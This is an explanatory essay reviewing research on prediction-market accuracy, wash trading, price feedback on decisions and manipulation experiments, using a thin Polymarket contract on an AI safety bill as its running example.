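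Cheap contracts are also overpriced near the deadline, when waiting for the payout costs almost nothing. Horse-race betting has long shown the same pattern, known as favorite-longshot bias, in which outsiders win less often than their odds imply and favorites win more often. Bürgi and colleagues measured it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Events with higher prices did happen more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

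Pricing errors of two or three points can produce large losses for buyers of low-priced contracts and small gains for buyers of high-priced ones. Buyers of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time lose 40% of their stake on average, while buyers of a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gain about 3%.

People who accepted a standing offer lost 31% on average, compared with 10% for those who posted the offers. Bürgi and colleagues had to assume that traders overestimate small chances to reproduce these results. In their preferred version of the model, the average belief lies 9% of the way from the true chance toward 50%, so traders give an event with a 5% chance about 9%. Disagreement between traders alone wasn't enough, because people who posted offers would then have made money on cheap contracts.

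For political contracts, the estimates imply that a Yes contract priced at 13 cents was worth about 11.4 cents. This is an imprecise average from contracts close to their deadlines, so the 1.6-cent difference can't simply be subtracted from the price of a contract on an AI bill with seven months to run. The difference is, however, in the same direction as the effect of the cost of waiting.

The bias was somewhat stronger in the fifth of contracts with the lowest volume, but still clear in the fifth with the highest. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found a related pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, which was that people bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. The profit from their mistakes helps market makers absorb losses to better-informed traders. Most bills never become law, so people could easily make the same mistake with a contract on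 a new AI bill.

### Volume that adds no information

Wash trading inflates volume, which people often take as a sign that many traders stand behind a price. In a wash trade, one person or a colluding group buys and sells the same contracts, so the recorded volume grows while nobody's overall position changes. US law prohibits the practice.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for wash trades in the complete record of trades on Polymarket's international exchange from November 2022 to October 2025. The method first scores each account on how consistently it closes out its positions. Many honest traders do that too, so the method then repeatedly adjusts each account's score toward the scores of the accounts it trades with. Accounts that consistently close their positions and trade almost entirely with others that do the same end up with scores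 near 1. The method counts trades between high-scoring accounts as likely wash trades.

By this measure, nearly 25% of all volume looked like wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% that October. It also varied by subject:

| Category | Share of volume that looked like wash trading |
|---|---|
| Sports | 45% |
| Elections | 17% |
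| Politics | 12% |
| Crypto | 3% |

These are estimates, since nobody can prove from the record alone that two accounts were colluding. There was a plausible motive, though, because many users expected Polymarket to reward active accounts with a new cryptocurrency. Polymarket also didn't check identities and charged no trading fees at the time. It has since introduced fees, which make wash trading more expensive.

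Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market." It may still attract attention, because Polymarket's home page ranks contracts by 24-hour volume. If the 12% figure for politics held for the AI safety contract, about $12,000 of its $99,000 would be fake. But that figure is an average across thousands of contracts, so it doesn't establish whether any of the trading in this one was fake.

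Genuine trades can be just as uninformative. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) relays a Wired report on such trades. Buying the known winner for 99 cents may be a sensible way to earn a cent, but it adds nothing to a forecast.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective tested depth directly in contracts on the 2026 midterms. By August 10, traders had bet $133 million on that year's congressional races through 7,466 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket's two exchanges. Fifty races drew 95% of Kalshi's volume, and 87% of Polymarket's markets had a volume below $10,000. In 69% of those small markets that had a current order book, $100 was enough to move the price by 5 cents or more.

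Most of these contracts had few traders. Four in five Polymarket markets had 100 or fewer accounts, and the top 1% of accounts made up 68% of the volume. The Collective noted that only 8% of the 2024 total had been bet by the same stage, and expected more money to arrive as the election approached, but a contract on an AI bill has no election day to attract more traders.

By the Collective's measures, Polymarket's AI safety contract was better traded than most. It had almost 600 traders and, over more than six months, had built up nearly ten times the $10,000 volume threshold. Its price still fell seven points in a day on about $150 of trading, because past volume doesn't leave any open offers in the order book.

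## When the price affects the decision it forecasts

A price that falls seven points on about $150 of trading matters little if nobody acts on it. But if supporters of an AI bill check the market before deciding whether to keep working on the bill, the price helps determine whether it passes. An accurate forecast then has to account for its own effect on the outcome.

### The self-consistent price

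Let p be the price and q the true chance that the bill passes. The simplest version of feedback is a straight line:

q(p) = a + b·p

The number a is the chance when the market price is 0%, and b is how many points the chance rises for each point the price rises. If nobody pays attention to the market, b is zero and the chance is a.

Take a = 10% and b = 0.5, both invented. A price of 10% would be too low, because once people had seen it the chance would be 10% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. A price of 15% would also be too low, since the chance would then be 17.5%. Only one price equals the chance that it brings about:

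p* = a / (1 − b) = 0.10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20%

Traders can find the 20% price without the formula. Below 20%, Yes contracts are worth more than they cost, so traders buy them, and above 20% they sell.

The 20% price is an accurate forecast, but movements in the price exaggerate changes in the bill's underlying support. If a senator's endorsement adds 5 points to that support, the price rises by 10 points, to 30%, because the higher price itself attracts more support.

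Feedback also gives people a reason to move the price. If someone holds it at 40% while legislators decide, the true chance becomes 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%. The price is still 10 points too high, but the bill is 10 points more likely to pass than it would have been. The manipulator also loses less money, because a contract that cost 40 cents is worth 30 cents instead of 20. This assumes that the manipulator can keep the price at 40% while other traders try to profit by selling.

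### Warnings and tipping points

The number b is negative if a high price provokes resistance. Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would override state AI rules. Opponents do little while the bill looks doomed but start calling their senators once it looks likely to pass. With a = 60% and b = −0.5, the self-consistent price is 60% / 1.5 = 40%. A price of 60% would be too high, because it would provoke enough opposition to cut the chance of passage to 30%.

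The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reactions like this made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the formal reply to two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on bandwagon and underdog effects in election forecasts. They showed that a public forecast can change events and still come true. Such a forecast exists if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

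Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance of the event up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast is correct.

Traders might still fail to find the point. If they kept resetting the price to the chance the last price had produced, the price of the override law would go from 60% to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%. The price converges this way only if b is between −1 and 1. If the reaction is stronger, each new price is further from the point than the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar condition for machine-learning models that developers keep retraining on data the models have influenced.

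There can also be more than one self-consistent price. Suppose legislators ignore a bill priced below 20% and treat it as a serious prospect above 50%. Its true chance is 10% at any price up to 20%, climbs steadily to 70% as the price goes from 20% to 50%, and stays at 70% after that. The price then matches the true chance at 10%, 30% and 70%.

The middle equilibrium, at 30%, is unstable. At a price of 31% the true chance is 32%, so traders buy, and the price rises to 70%. At 29% the true chance is 28%, so traders sell, and the price falls to 10%. The same bill with the same supporters could end up at either price, and in a thin market a few hundred dollars of trading might determine which.

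### Why accuracy doesn't rule out feedback

Kalshi says that events priced at a 60% chance on its markets happen nearly 60% of the time, according to ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026). This match, which forecasters call calibration, is good evidence that prices aren't wildly wrong, but it can't rule out that they influence the outcomes.

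If 200 identical bills had the S-shaped feedback just described, the price could settle at 10% for half of them and at 70% for the other half. About 10 of the first hundred would then become law, and about 70 of the second. The market would be perfectly calibrated, even though the two groups differed only in price.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find calibrated forecasts, however the forecasts influence events. It also proves that such forecasts can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. An observer who looked only at the forecasts and outcomes might conclude that the forecaster had no influence on events and was just very good at predicting them.

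Perdomo's work belongs to performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that began in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The site therefore recommends it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. They point out that such a model can succeed either by learning how people behave or by steering them toward more predictable behavior.

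Finding b for a real bill is therefore hard. If a price rises and the bill then passes, the price may have helped, or traders may have noticed that the bill was doing well. Separating the two requires a price change unrelated to the bill's prospects.

### How a price could reach an AI bill

News coverage is the best-documented way for a price to affect the decision it forecasts. Kalshi announced partnerships with CNN and CNBC in December 2025 and with Fox in March 2026 (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026, *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*). Polymarket signed an exclusive deal in January 2026 with Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*. It also has a partnership with the newsletter platform Substack (Yoon, 2026, *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?*). Articles already quote prices on AI policy without any such deal. Miller's article and the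 one MEXC carried both quoted Polymarket's 13% for an AI safety bill.

Readers can mistake these numbers for something more certain than a forecast. In June 2026, market odds favored the Republican Spencer Pratt to advance from the Los Angeles mayoral primary. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) describes how right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud after he lost. Some of the misleading posts carried "paid partnership" tags, and Kalshi has since told its paid partners not to question official results.

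A quoted price could affect a vote in Congress by creating common knowledge, which is how *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that public prices work. Twenty senators might each privately think an AI bill has a chance, yet do nothing because none knows that the others agree. If television news reports a price of 40%, they all see the same number, and each knows that the others have seen it. Party leaders could then set aside floor time, and other senators could sign on as cosponsors, which would make b positive.

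Nechepurenko's main example is President Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 race. Polymarket's odds that he would drop out rose from about 19% before his June debate to roughly 50% the next day, and donors and party figures considered those odds when judging his position. But the same people had watched the debate, so the episode can't show how much the odds influenced them beyond the debate itself.

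Nechepurenko also proposes an index of how much influence a price move should have. It multiplies measures of whether the move lasts, whether trading is mostly in one direction, and whether many traders take part. Donald Trump's price jumped 11 points after the debate but was up only 2 points four hours later, for a score of about 0.15. It also jumped 11 points after the July assassination attempt and stayed there, for a score of about 0.68.

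These scores predict influence rather than measure it, and applying them to a thin contract would be risky. A price can last because nobody is trading. One-sided trading may reflect agreement, but Nechepurenko notes that manipulation of a thin market looks the same.

Lobbying and donations could make b negative or positive. An industry group has little reason to spend money against a bill priced at 5% and a strong reason at 50%, which makes b negative. Donors who favor the bill might also wait until it looks viable, which makes b positive. If supporters' reactions contribute +0.3 and opponents' contribute −0.3, the total is zero, and the price has no net effect on the bill's chances even though it redirects a lot of money on both sides.

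The market price might also affect a bill's chances by changing companies' compliance plans. A developer that sees a 13% chance of mandatory safety testing may put off hiring testers, while one that sees a 70% chance may hire them now. Once a developer has paid for testers, the law would cost it less, so it has less reason to fight the bill.

These accounts of legislators, lobbyists, donors and companies are conjecture. They assume that professionals take the prices seriously, and some don't. *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* (Kennard, August 2026) reported that operatives were advising campaigns not to trust prediction markets. People who work on a bill every day also have better sources than a contract with $31 of daily trading. The price seems more likely to sway people less involved with the bill, such as a small donor or a reporter new to the subject.

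### Which price jumps make the news

Ibrahim and Zaki measured the link between prices and news coverage directly, using 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 and 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. Using a language model, they found 1,582 sentences in the articles that quoted market odds and matched 918 of them to a specific contract. Two people checked a sample of 303 sentences without seeing the model's answers, and the first found that the model had matched the right contract about 98% of the time.

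They then identified 44,976 sudden jumps, defined as price moves of at least five points during unusually heavy one-sided trading. For each market, they compared how often articles on its subject quoted its odds in the days after a jump and in ordinary weeks. The rate was about 33% higher after a jump. Some articles from the day of a jump may have been published before it, and counting only articles from later days lowered the figure to about 27%.

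The size of the jump mattered less than expected, and reporters mostly quoted markets that were already well known. An increase of one standard deviation in a market's earlier trading volume, the measure of prominence, raised the odds that the press would quote it within three days by about 84%. The same increase in the cost of moving the price raised the odds by about 35%, and in the size of the jump by about 17%.

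To estimate the cost of moving a price, Ibrahim and Zaki measured how far prices usually moved for each dollar of net buying or selling. They detected an effect for only 43% of the contracts they tested. They then calculated what they call "epistemic leverage" by dividing the typical cost of a five-point move by the share of jumps that the press quoted within a week. For politics, that is $15,766 / 3.47%, or about $455,000.

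| Topic | Change in quotation rate after a jump | Cost of a five-point move | Jumps quoted within a week | Cost divided by share quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | +2% | $7,020 | 2.39% | $293,000 |
| Finance | +42% | $22,363 | 5.57% | $401,000 |
| Politics | +46% | $15,766 | 3.47% | $455,000 |
| Crypto | +8% | $23,048 | 2.19% | $1.05 million |
| Technology | −7% | $8,228 | 0.68% | $1.20 million |
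| Sports | +104% | $41,014 | 0.74% | $5.58 million |
| Weather | +7% | $16,488 | 0% | Undefined |

Ibrahim and Zaki used 2024 to look for patterns and 2025 to test them. The increase in the quotation rate after a jump appeared again in 2025 for sports, politics, finance and crypto, but not for technology, where the rate was about 27% higher after a jump in 2024 and about 9% lower in 2025. They suggest that reporters cover product announcements directly and have little need for market odds. A contract on an AI bill could reasonably count as either politics or technology, so it is unclear which result applies.

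Getting press coverage by moving a price cost roughly as much in thin markets as in prominent ones. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point move cost about $5,200, but the press quoted only 0.55% of jumps. In the most prominent fifth, it cost about $56,900, and the press quoted 6.93%. The expected cost per quoted jump was between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million at every level of prominence. Polymarket's AI safety contract, with 1,678 transactions in all, would probably rank in the lowest fifth or below it.

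The $455,000 for politics is roughly what a trader would have to spend on 29 separate five-point pushes, assuming the press quoted one in 29, as it did with ordinary jumps. Spending that much wouldn't guarantee coverage. Many of the ordinary jumps probably came with real news, and reporters might be less interested in one that didn't. The trader could also lose much less than the amount spent, because they could sell the contracts afterward. Ibrahim and Zaki note that campaigns, industry groups and governments can afford even a seven-figure sum.

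None of this proves that price jumps cause coverage. A court ruling or a leaked draft could move the price and prompt an article on the same day. To allow for this, Ibrahim and Zaki compared markets whose prices jumped with markets on the same topic whose prices didn't jump that week. The markets with price jumps were still quoted more often, but the news may have concerned those markets in particular. The study also didn't test whether readers believed the odds or acted on them.

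Most of the partnerships began after the study period. Among the jumps for which Ibrahim and Zaki could classify the first outlet to quote the odds, that outlet was a partner of any exchange in only 17 cases and unaffiliated in 613. They suggest using the partnerships' start dates as a natural experiment, since a deal can put odds in front of editors without changing the events.

### What published odds do to voters

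Experiments can settle cause and effect, because the researcher decides who sees which number. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments on election forecasts. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some saw the leading candidate's expected share of the vote, and others saw the same forecast expressed as a chance of winning. A 55% share corresponded to an 87% chance.

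People who saw the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote. Those who saw the 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide. Nearly one in ten of the people shown only a chance of winning gave almost the same number as their estimate of the candidate's vote share.

The second experiment was a game in which 1,171 people voted for teams. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before players decided, the researchers showed them a randomly assigned vote share and chance of winning. Moving the chance of winning 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by about 3.4 percentage points, and moving it 40 points lowered voting by about 6.9. The vote share had no detectable effect.

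A player interested only in money would vote if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%, since winning instead of losing was worth $4. Players didn't follow that rule closely. They seem to have considered more loosely whether their vote might matter, and lopsided odds made that seem less likely.

In real elections the effects look smaller. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay whose author consults for an investor in Kalshi, reviews several studies. In one, telling some Massachusetts voters that a single vote had decided the previous election in their district barely changed turnout in the rerun. In another, showing voters different poll results changed their beliefs about how close the race was but hardly affected whether they voted. In Swiss referendums, well-publicized close polls raised turnout by a few percentage points.

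Published odds can also move other markets. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. The forecast couldn't change votes already cast, but the Republicans' price on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields ticked up. Westwood and colleagues see these market moves as a sign that forecasts influence traders, although some traders may have misread the same counts.

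The voting experiments probably apply better to an AI bill's supporters outside Congress than to members of Congress, because only a few hundred members vote on the bill and each knows that their vote may count. A supporter who would otherwise phone a senator may not bother if the market puts the bill at 5% or at 95%. If many supporters reason this way, both prices hurt the bill, so b would be positive at low prices and negative at high ones.

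### When officials act on the price

Feedback is strongest when the person watching the price can decide the outcome. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) studied a central bank that sets policy to keep private forecasts of inflation on target. If the policy works, forecasters expect the bank to correct any problem, so they always predict inflation on target, and the bank can no longer learn about problems from their forecasts. They showed that strict targeting of this kind usually leaves no consistent set of expectations, and concluded that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but needs its own model of the economy.

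*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) identifies a related problem in financial markets. If a company's board fires bad chief executives, a middling share price may mean either that the chief executive is mediocre and likely to stay, or that they are terrible and about to be fired. Knowledge at Wharton calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect and gives the example of a troubled bank. Investors who expect a government rescue bid up the bank's securities, and the price no longer shows regulators that the bank needs rescuing.

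The same thing could happen to an AI regulator. Suppose a contract pays if an AI system causes a major accident this year. Traders know the underlying risk, meaning the chance of an accident if the regulator does nothing, but the regulator doesn't. It can impose emergency restrictions that halve the risk. Because these are costly, it wants to use them only when the underlying risk is above 40%. If traders expect it to get every decision right, the price will match the last column:

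| Underlying risk | Right decision | Chance of an accident afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Do nothing | 20% |
| 30% | Do nothing | 30% |
| 50% | Restrict | 25% |
| 60% | Restrict | 30% |
| 80% | Restrict | 40% |

A price of 30% could therefore mean an underlying risk of 30% or of 60%. The regulator should do nothing in the first case and act in the second, but it can't tell from the price which case it faces.

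The regulator might instead use a simple rule and impose restrictions whenever the price is above 40%. Suppose the risk is 60% without restrictions and 30% with them. A price of 60% triggers the restrictions, so the price should be 30%. But at 30% the regulator does nothing, so the price should be 60%. No price is self-consistent, and Simon's argument that one exists doesn't apply, because it requires the regulator's response to change continuously with the price and this response jumps at 40%.

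A softer rule restores a consistent price but makes it almost useless. Suppose the chance that the regulator acts climbs steadily from zero at a price of 39% to certainty at 41%. The self-consistent prices are then:

| Underlying risk | Price | Chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39.8% | 41% |
| 60% | 40.3% | 66% |
| 80% | 41.0% | 98% |

Although traders know the risk exactly, a 30-point difference in that risk moves the price by about one point, which nobody could detect in a market with a 2-cent spread. When the risk is 50%, the regulator fails to act more often than not, even though it would want to act.

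The regulator would benefit from better information of its own. In the first table's setup, any two risks that share a price are at least 20 points apart, so inspectors whose own estimates were always within 9 points of the truth could tell which risk was the true one. In the model of Bond and colleagues, officials with precise information can learn what they don't already know from the price. With moderately precise information, they may misread the price and step in too often or too rarely. With poor information, they can't rely on the price to make the right decisions.

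The problem disappears if intervention lowers the price, as the bad news does. Bond and colleagues give the example of a regulator that sells off a failing bank's assets to repay depositors, which hurts the bank's other investors. A weaker bank then always has a lower price, so each price corresponds to a single level of risk.

They also suggest a second market, on whether the official will intervene. If the accident contract is at 30%, the underlying risk is about 30% when the contract on restrictions is near zero, and about 60% when it is near 100%. But the regulator's own staff would be the best-informed traders in the second market, and the regulator must not base its decision on that market's price. If it restricted AI systems only when traders expected it to, a price of either 0% or 100% would prove correct, whatever the risk.

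*Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) found that a government sometimes does best to commit to relying less on market prices, because heavy reliance can make them less informative. A publicly known trigger has another drawback in a thin market. Anyone who wants the restrictions knows that the price has to reach 41% and can see from the order book how much it would cost to push it there.

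## Trading to shift the price

Pushing a price up to a regulator's trigger works only if the price stays there until the regulator checks it. In a 2004 review, Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation had hardly any visible effect on prices after a short transition. They attributed this to the profit other traders can make by correcting a wrong price.

### How a manipulator could make prices more accurate

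Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, took this argument further. They adapted a model of trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Kyle's market has an informed trader who knows what a contract is worth and "noise traders" who buy or sell for unrelated reasons. Market makers see only everyone's combined order and set the price from that. They can't tell whose orders are whose, so the noise traders give the informed trader cover. Her expected profit is

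½ × V × N

where V is the typical error in the price before she trades, and N is the typical size of the noise traders' combined order (both are standard deviations).

Hanson and Oprea model a manipulator who wants the price close to some target. Suppose everyone expects an industry group to sell 2,000 Yes contracts to make an AI bill look doomed. Market makers will ignore the first 2,000 contracts sold, so those sales won't move the price. Only the difference between what the group sells and what traders expected affects the price, and that difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The average target therefore has no effect on prices, while uncertainty about the target acts as extra noise.

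Extra noise makes research more profitable. If the price is typically 10 cents off and noise traders' orders typically come to 1,000 contracts, an informed trader expects to make ½ × 10¢ × 1,000 = $50. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise the noise to 5,000 contracts, the informed trader expects to make $250. A careful count of likely votes that takes a day's work worth $200 is therefore profitable only with the manipulator in the market. In Kyle's model, the informed trader's orders then remove half of the uncertainty about the contract's value (measured as variance), however much noise there is.

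In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson concluded that rich manipulators with legislative agendas would be good for markets on climate change, as long as almost anyone can trade.

### What the argument needs from an AI contract

The argument depends on informed traders with money, and on enough profit to attract them. In the thin order book described earlier, the trader who spent $500 on Yes expected to lose $98. Everyone else together could expect to win at most that much from her, which wouldn't pay for the day's vote count. Other people therefore have little reason to correct manipulation when it is cheap.

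Traders must also allow for manipulation, and by about the right amount on average. They are plausibly unsure of its direction, since some AI companies would like a bill to look doomed and some advocacy groups would like it to look viable. But traders in an AI contract could also think a sudden jump comes from a lobbyist or committee aide with private information. If they follow the jump instead of betting against it, the manipulated price can last.

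Finally, the payoff must come soon enough. With seven months to wait, a trader who puts the chance at 13% would bet against the bill only if Yes traded above about 15.5 cents, so she would not trade against a two-point push. She would have more reason to bet if a push took Yes to 30 cents, because she could then buy No for 70 cents and receive 87 cents on average, a return of 24%.

Even if all three conditions hold, the model describes average accuracy, but someone who wants to influence a committee vote may need the price to be wrong for only one afternoon.

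### Manipulators in the laboratory

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an experiment that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published in 2006 to test the idea. People traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one amount it wouldn't pay and half knew the other, so together they knew which amount it would pay. In some sessions, several traders earned a bonus for a higher median price. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded a higher price and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

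In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers to an experimental market. The observers couldn't trade and had to guess from the market whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a particular answer. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

The manipulators in both experiments still lost money on their bad trades, and each could leave those trades to the other manipulators. Deck and colleagues removed these restraints. They gave eight ordinary traders 300 units of cash each and one manipulator 1,200, a third of all the money. The manipulator knew the right answer, kept none of the trading profit or loss, and earned money only when forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong answer.

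The manipulators succeeded in distorting prices. In sessions without them, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate from everyone's combined clues, or 0.59 when traders had extra cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so some of the difference may come from the particular people who took part. But a company that stands to lose millions from an AI bill resembles their manipulators more than the earlier ones, because losing a few thousand dollars on trades would hardly matter to it.

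The standing offers to buy and sell stayed informative even when the manipulators had distorted the trades. Someone who suspects manipulation may therefore learn more from these offers than from the last traded price.

Suspicion of manipulation can also do harm. In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), managers who thought someone might be manipulating the market relied too little on its prices and so chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

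### Racetracks and elections

*Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (Camerer, 1998) describes an experiment in which Camerer made bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then canceled them. Racetrack odds depend on how much money people have bet on each horse, so each bet visibly shortened the horse's odds until he canceled it. He compared each horse he bet on with another in the same race that had started at similar odds. The temporary bets drew slightly more money toward the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero and could have been due to chance.

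*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studies real and suspected attacks on election markets. On October 15, 2004, a single trader on the exchange TradeSports sold so many contracts on President Bush's reelection that the price fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically back to normal. A 13-point drop the previous month took about 45 minutes to disappear.

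Rhode and Strumpf also collected betting odds from New York newspapers between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly on elections. In 1916 people wagered $158 million in that market (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Democrats complained that Republicans were sending money to Wall Street to worsen President Wilson's odds and sway farmers upstate. Prices moved after suspected attacks like this but returned close to their earlier level within days.

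For a cleaner test, Rhode and Strumpf placed random bets on the 2000 presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run for research. Their bets made up about 2% of all trading. Prices jumped, then typically returned to their earlier levels within a few hours.

The October 2004 attack may still have succeeded as publicity. It cost about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

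### Two very large traders

During the 2012 election, one trader held a price in place for hours on Intrade, then the largest exchange for bets on the election. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) found the trader in Intrade's complete records. The trader supplied a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney over the last two weeks of the campaign.

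The trader used large standing offers to hold Obama's price down. On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade's order book contained offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30%, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Anyone who wanted to push Obama above 71% had to buy all of those first. That evening, the trader spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep the offers in place, while Obama's price on Betfair, a rival exchange, rose with the news. When the trader paused at about 9 p.m., Intrade's price jumped to match Betfair's.

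Other people could have bought Obama on Intrade and sold him on Betfair, where he had been 5 to 10 points more expensive for months. But they would have needed full deposits on both exchanges, one of them in pounds, and on election night nobody could send new money to Intrade in time. Neutral traders, who would bet on either candidate without strongly favoring one, could also have helped correct the price, but they accounted for only 15% of the volume.

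The trader lost almost $6.9 million. Rothschild and Sethi think the most likely motive was to keep up donations, morale and turnout for Romney, although they call the evidence inconclusive. They found that hedging against a fall in the stock market wouldn't have worked that year.

In a similar-looking case during the 2024 election, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026). The trader, whose bet won, appears to have been motivated by profit, so by the definition used here the bet was not price manipulation, even though it moved the price. In both years, anyone watching the market would have seen one very large buyer.

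### 817 random shocks

None of the election cases shows what the price would have done without the attack. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem with a randomized experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, between December 2023 and April 2024. In each market, they chose at random, with equal probability, whether to buy Yes until the price rose five points, buy No until it fell five points, or do nothing.

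The markets covered politics, wars, sport and, in many cases, the development of AI. Each had at least 10 traders and had been open for at least a week. They were also cheap to move, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where shifting the price five points would cost more than 200 units of play money, which was worth $2 as a donation to charity.

Immediately after the trades, average prices in the Yes and No groups were 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. If other traders had corrected the shocks, that gap would have closed. Most of it was still there two months later:

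| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already settled, where a shock could no longer affect the price. In the other 771, the gap was 5.9 points.

Traders reversed a quarter of the shift in the first week but only another 6% of it over the next three weeks. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts this slowdown. Each trader in the model is cautious and bets less as the price gets closer to her own estimate, so the correction weakens before it is complete. In their basic simulation, with 11 traders who disagree widely, prices recover only about 40% of a five-point shock.

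The model also allows traders to learn from the price:

new estimate = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old estimate

If λ is zero, traders ignore the price. If λ is 1, they believe it completely, and a shock lasts forever because nobody thinks that it was a mistake. An independent forecast should make traders rely less on the price, and the experiment fits that prediction. Markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus reversed about twice as much of the shift in a week:

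| Feature of the market | Reversed in a week if present or high | If absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% |
| Comments | 31% | 16% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The features also weren't assigned at random, so a busy market might resist manipulation for some other reason.

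Polymarket's AI safety contract has features on both sides of this table. It had attracted almost 600 traders, compared with an average of 27 in the experiment, but they can correct the price only if they come back to look at it. When the contract stood at 30 cents in May 2026, nobody had traded it in the previous 24 hours. Metaculus has a related question, but that question also counts executive orders, which makes it a poor check on the price.

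### Would real money make a difference?

Manifold users could donate their winnings to charity but couldn't turn them into cash, so they might have left errors that traders on a real-money exchange would have quickly corrected. Rasooly and Rozzi could test this when Manifold introduced a currency that users could exchange for dollars at nearly one to one.

They shocked 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025, this time by four points because news of the first experiment was circulating. The average shock cost $15.72 and the most expensive cost $175. Prices in the Yes group stayed above those in the No group on all six days with complete data, although the gap shrank substantially.

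The correction seemed faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed about 43% of the shift with real money and 51% with play money. With only 110 markets, the estimates are too imprecise to show which kind of money leads to a larger reversal, but they suggest that recent trading matters more than whether the money is real.

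This makes the result a reasonable guide to thin real-money contracts, although the trading systems differ. Manifold uses an automated market maker, so a pushed price stays where it is until somebody trades. On Kalshi or Polymarket, a market maker who thinks a jump is baseless can post new offers at the old price. If no market maker is paying attention, the two systems behave alike.

The experiment is a weaker guide to markets with millions of dollars in them. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price shift of the same size would last longer there, since it would cost more to reverse and look more like the work of a well-informed trader. Prices on TradeSports recovered quickly from attacks, which suggests the opposite, but those attacks were much cruder.

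### Why the studies disagree

The size of the push probably explains part of the disagreement. A fall from 54 to 10 within minutes, with no news, is obviously strange, while a five-point change on a question few people follow looks like an ordinary revision. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very large pushes may fail because nobody finds them credible.
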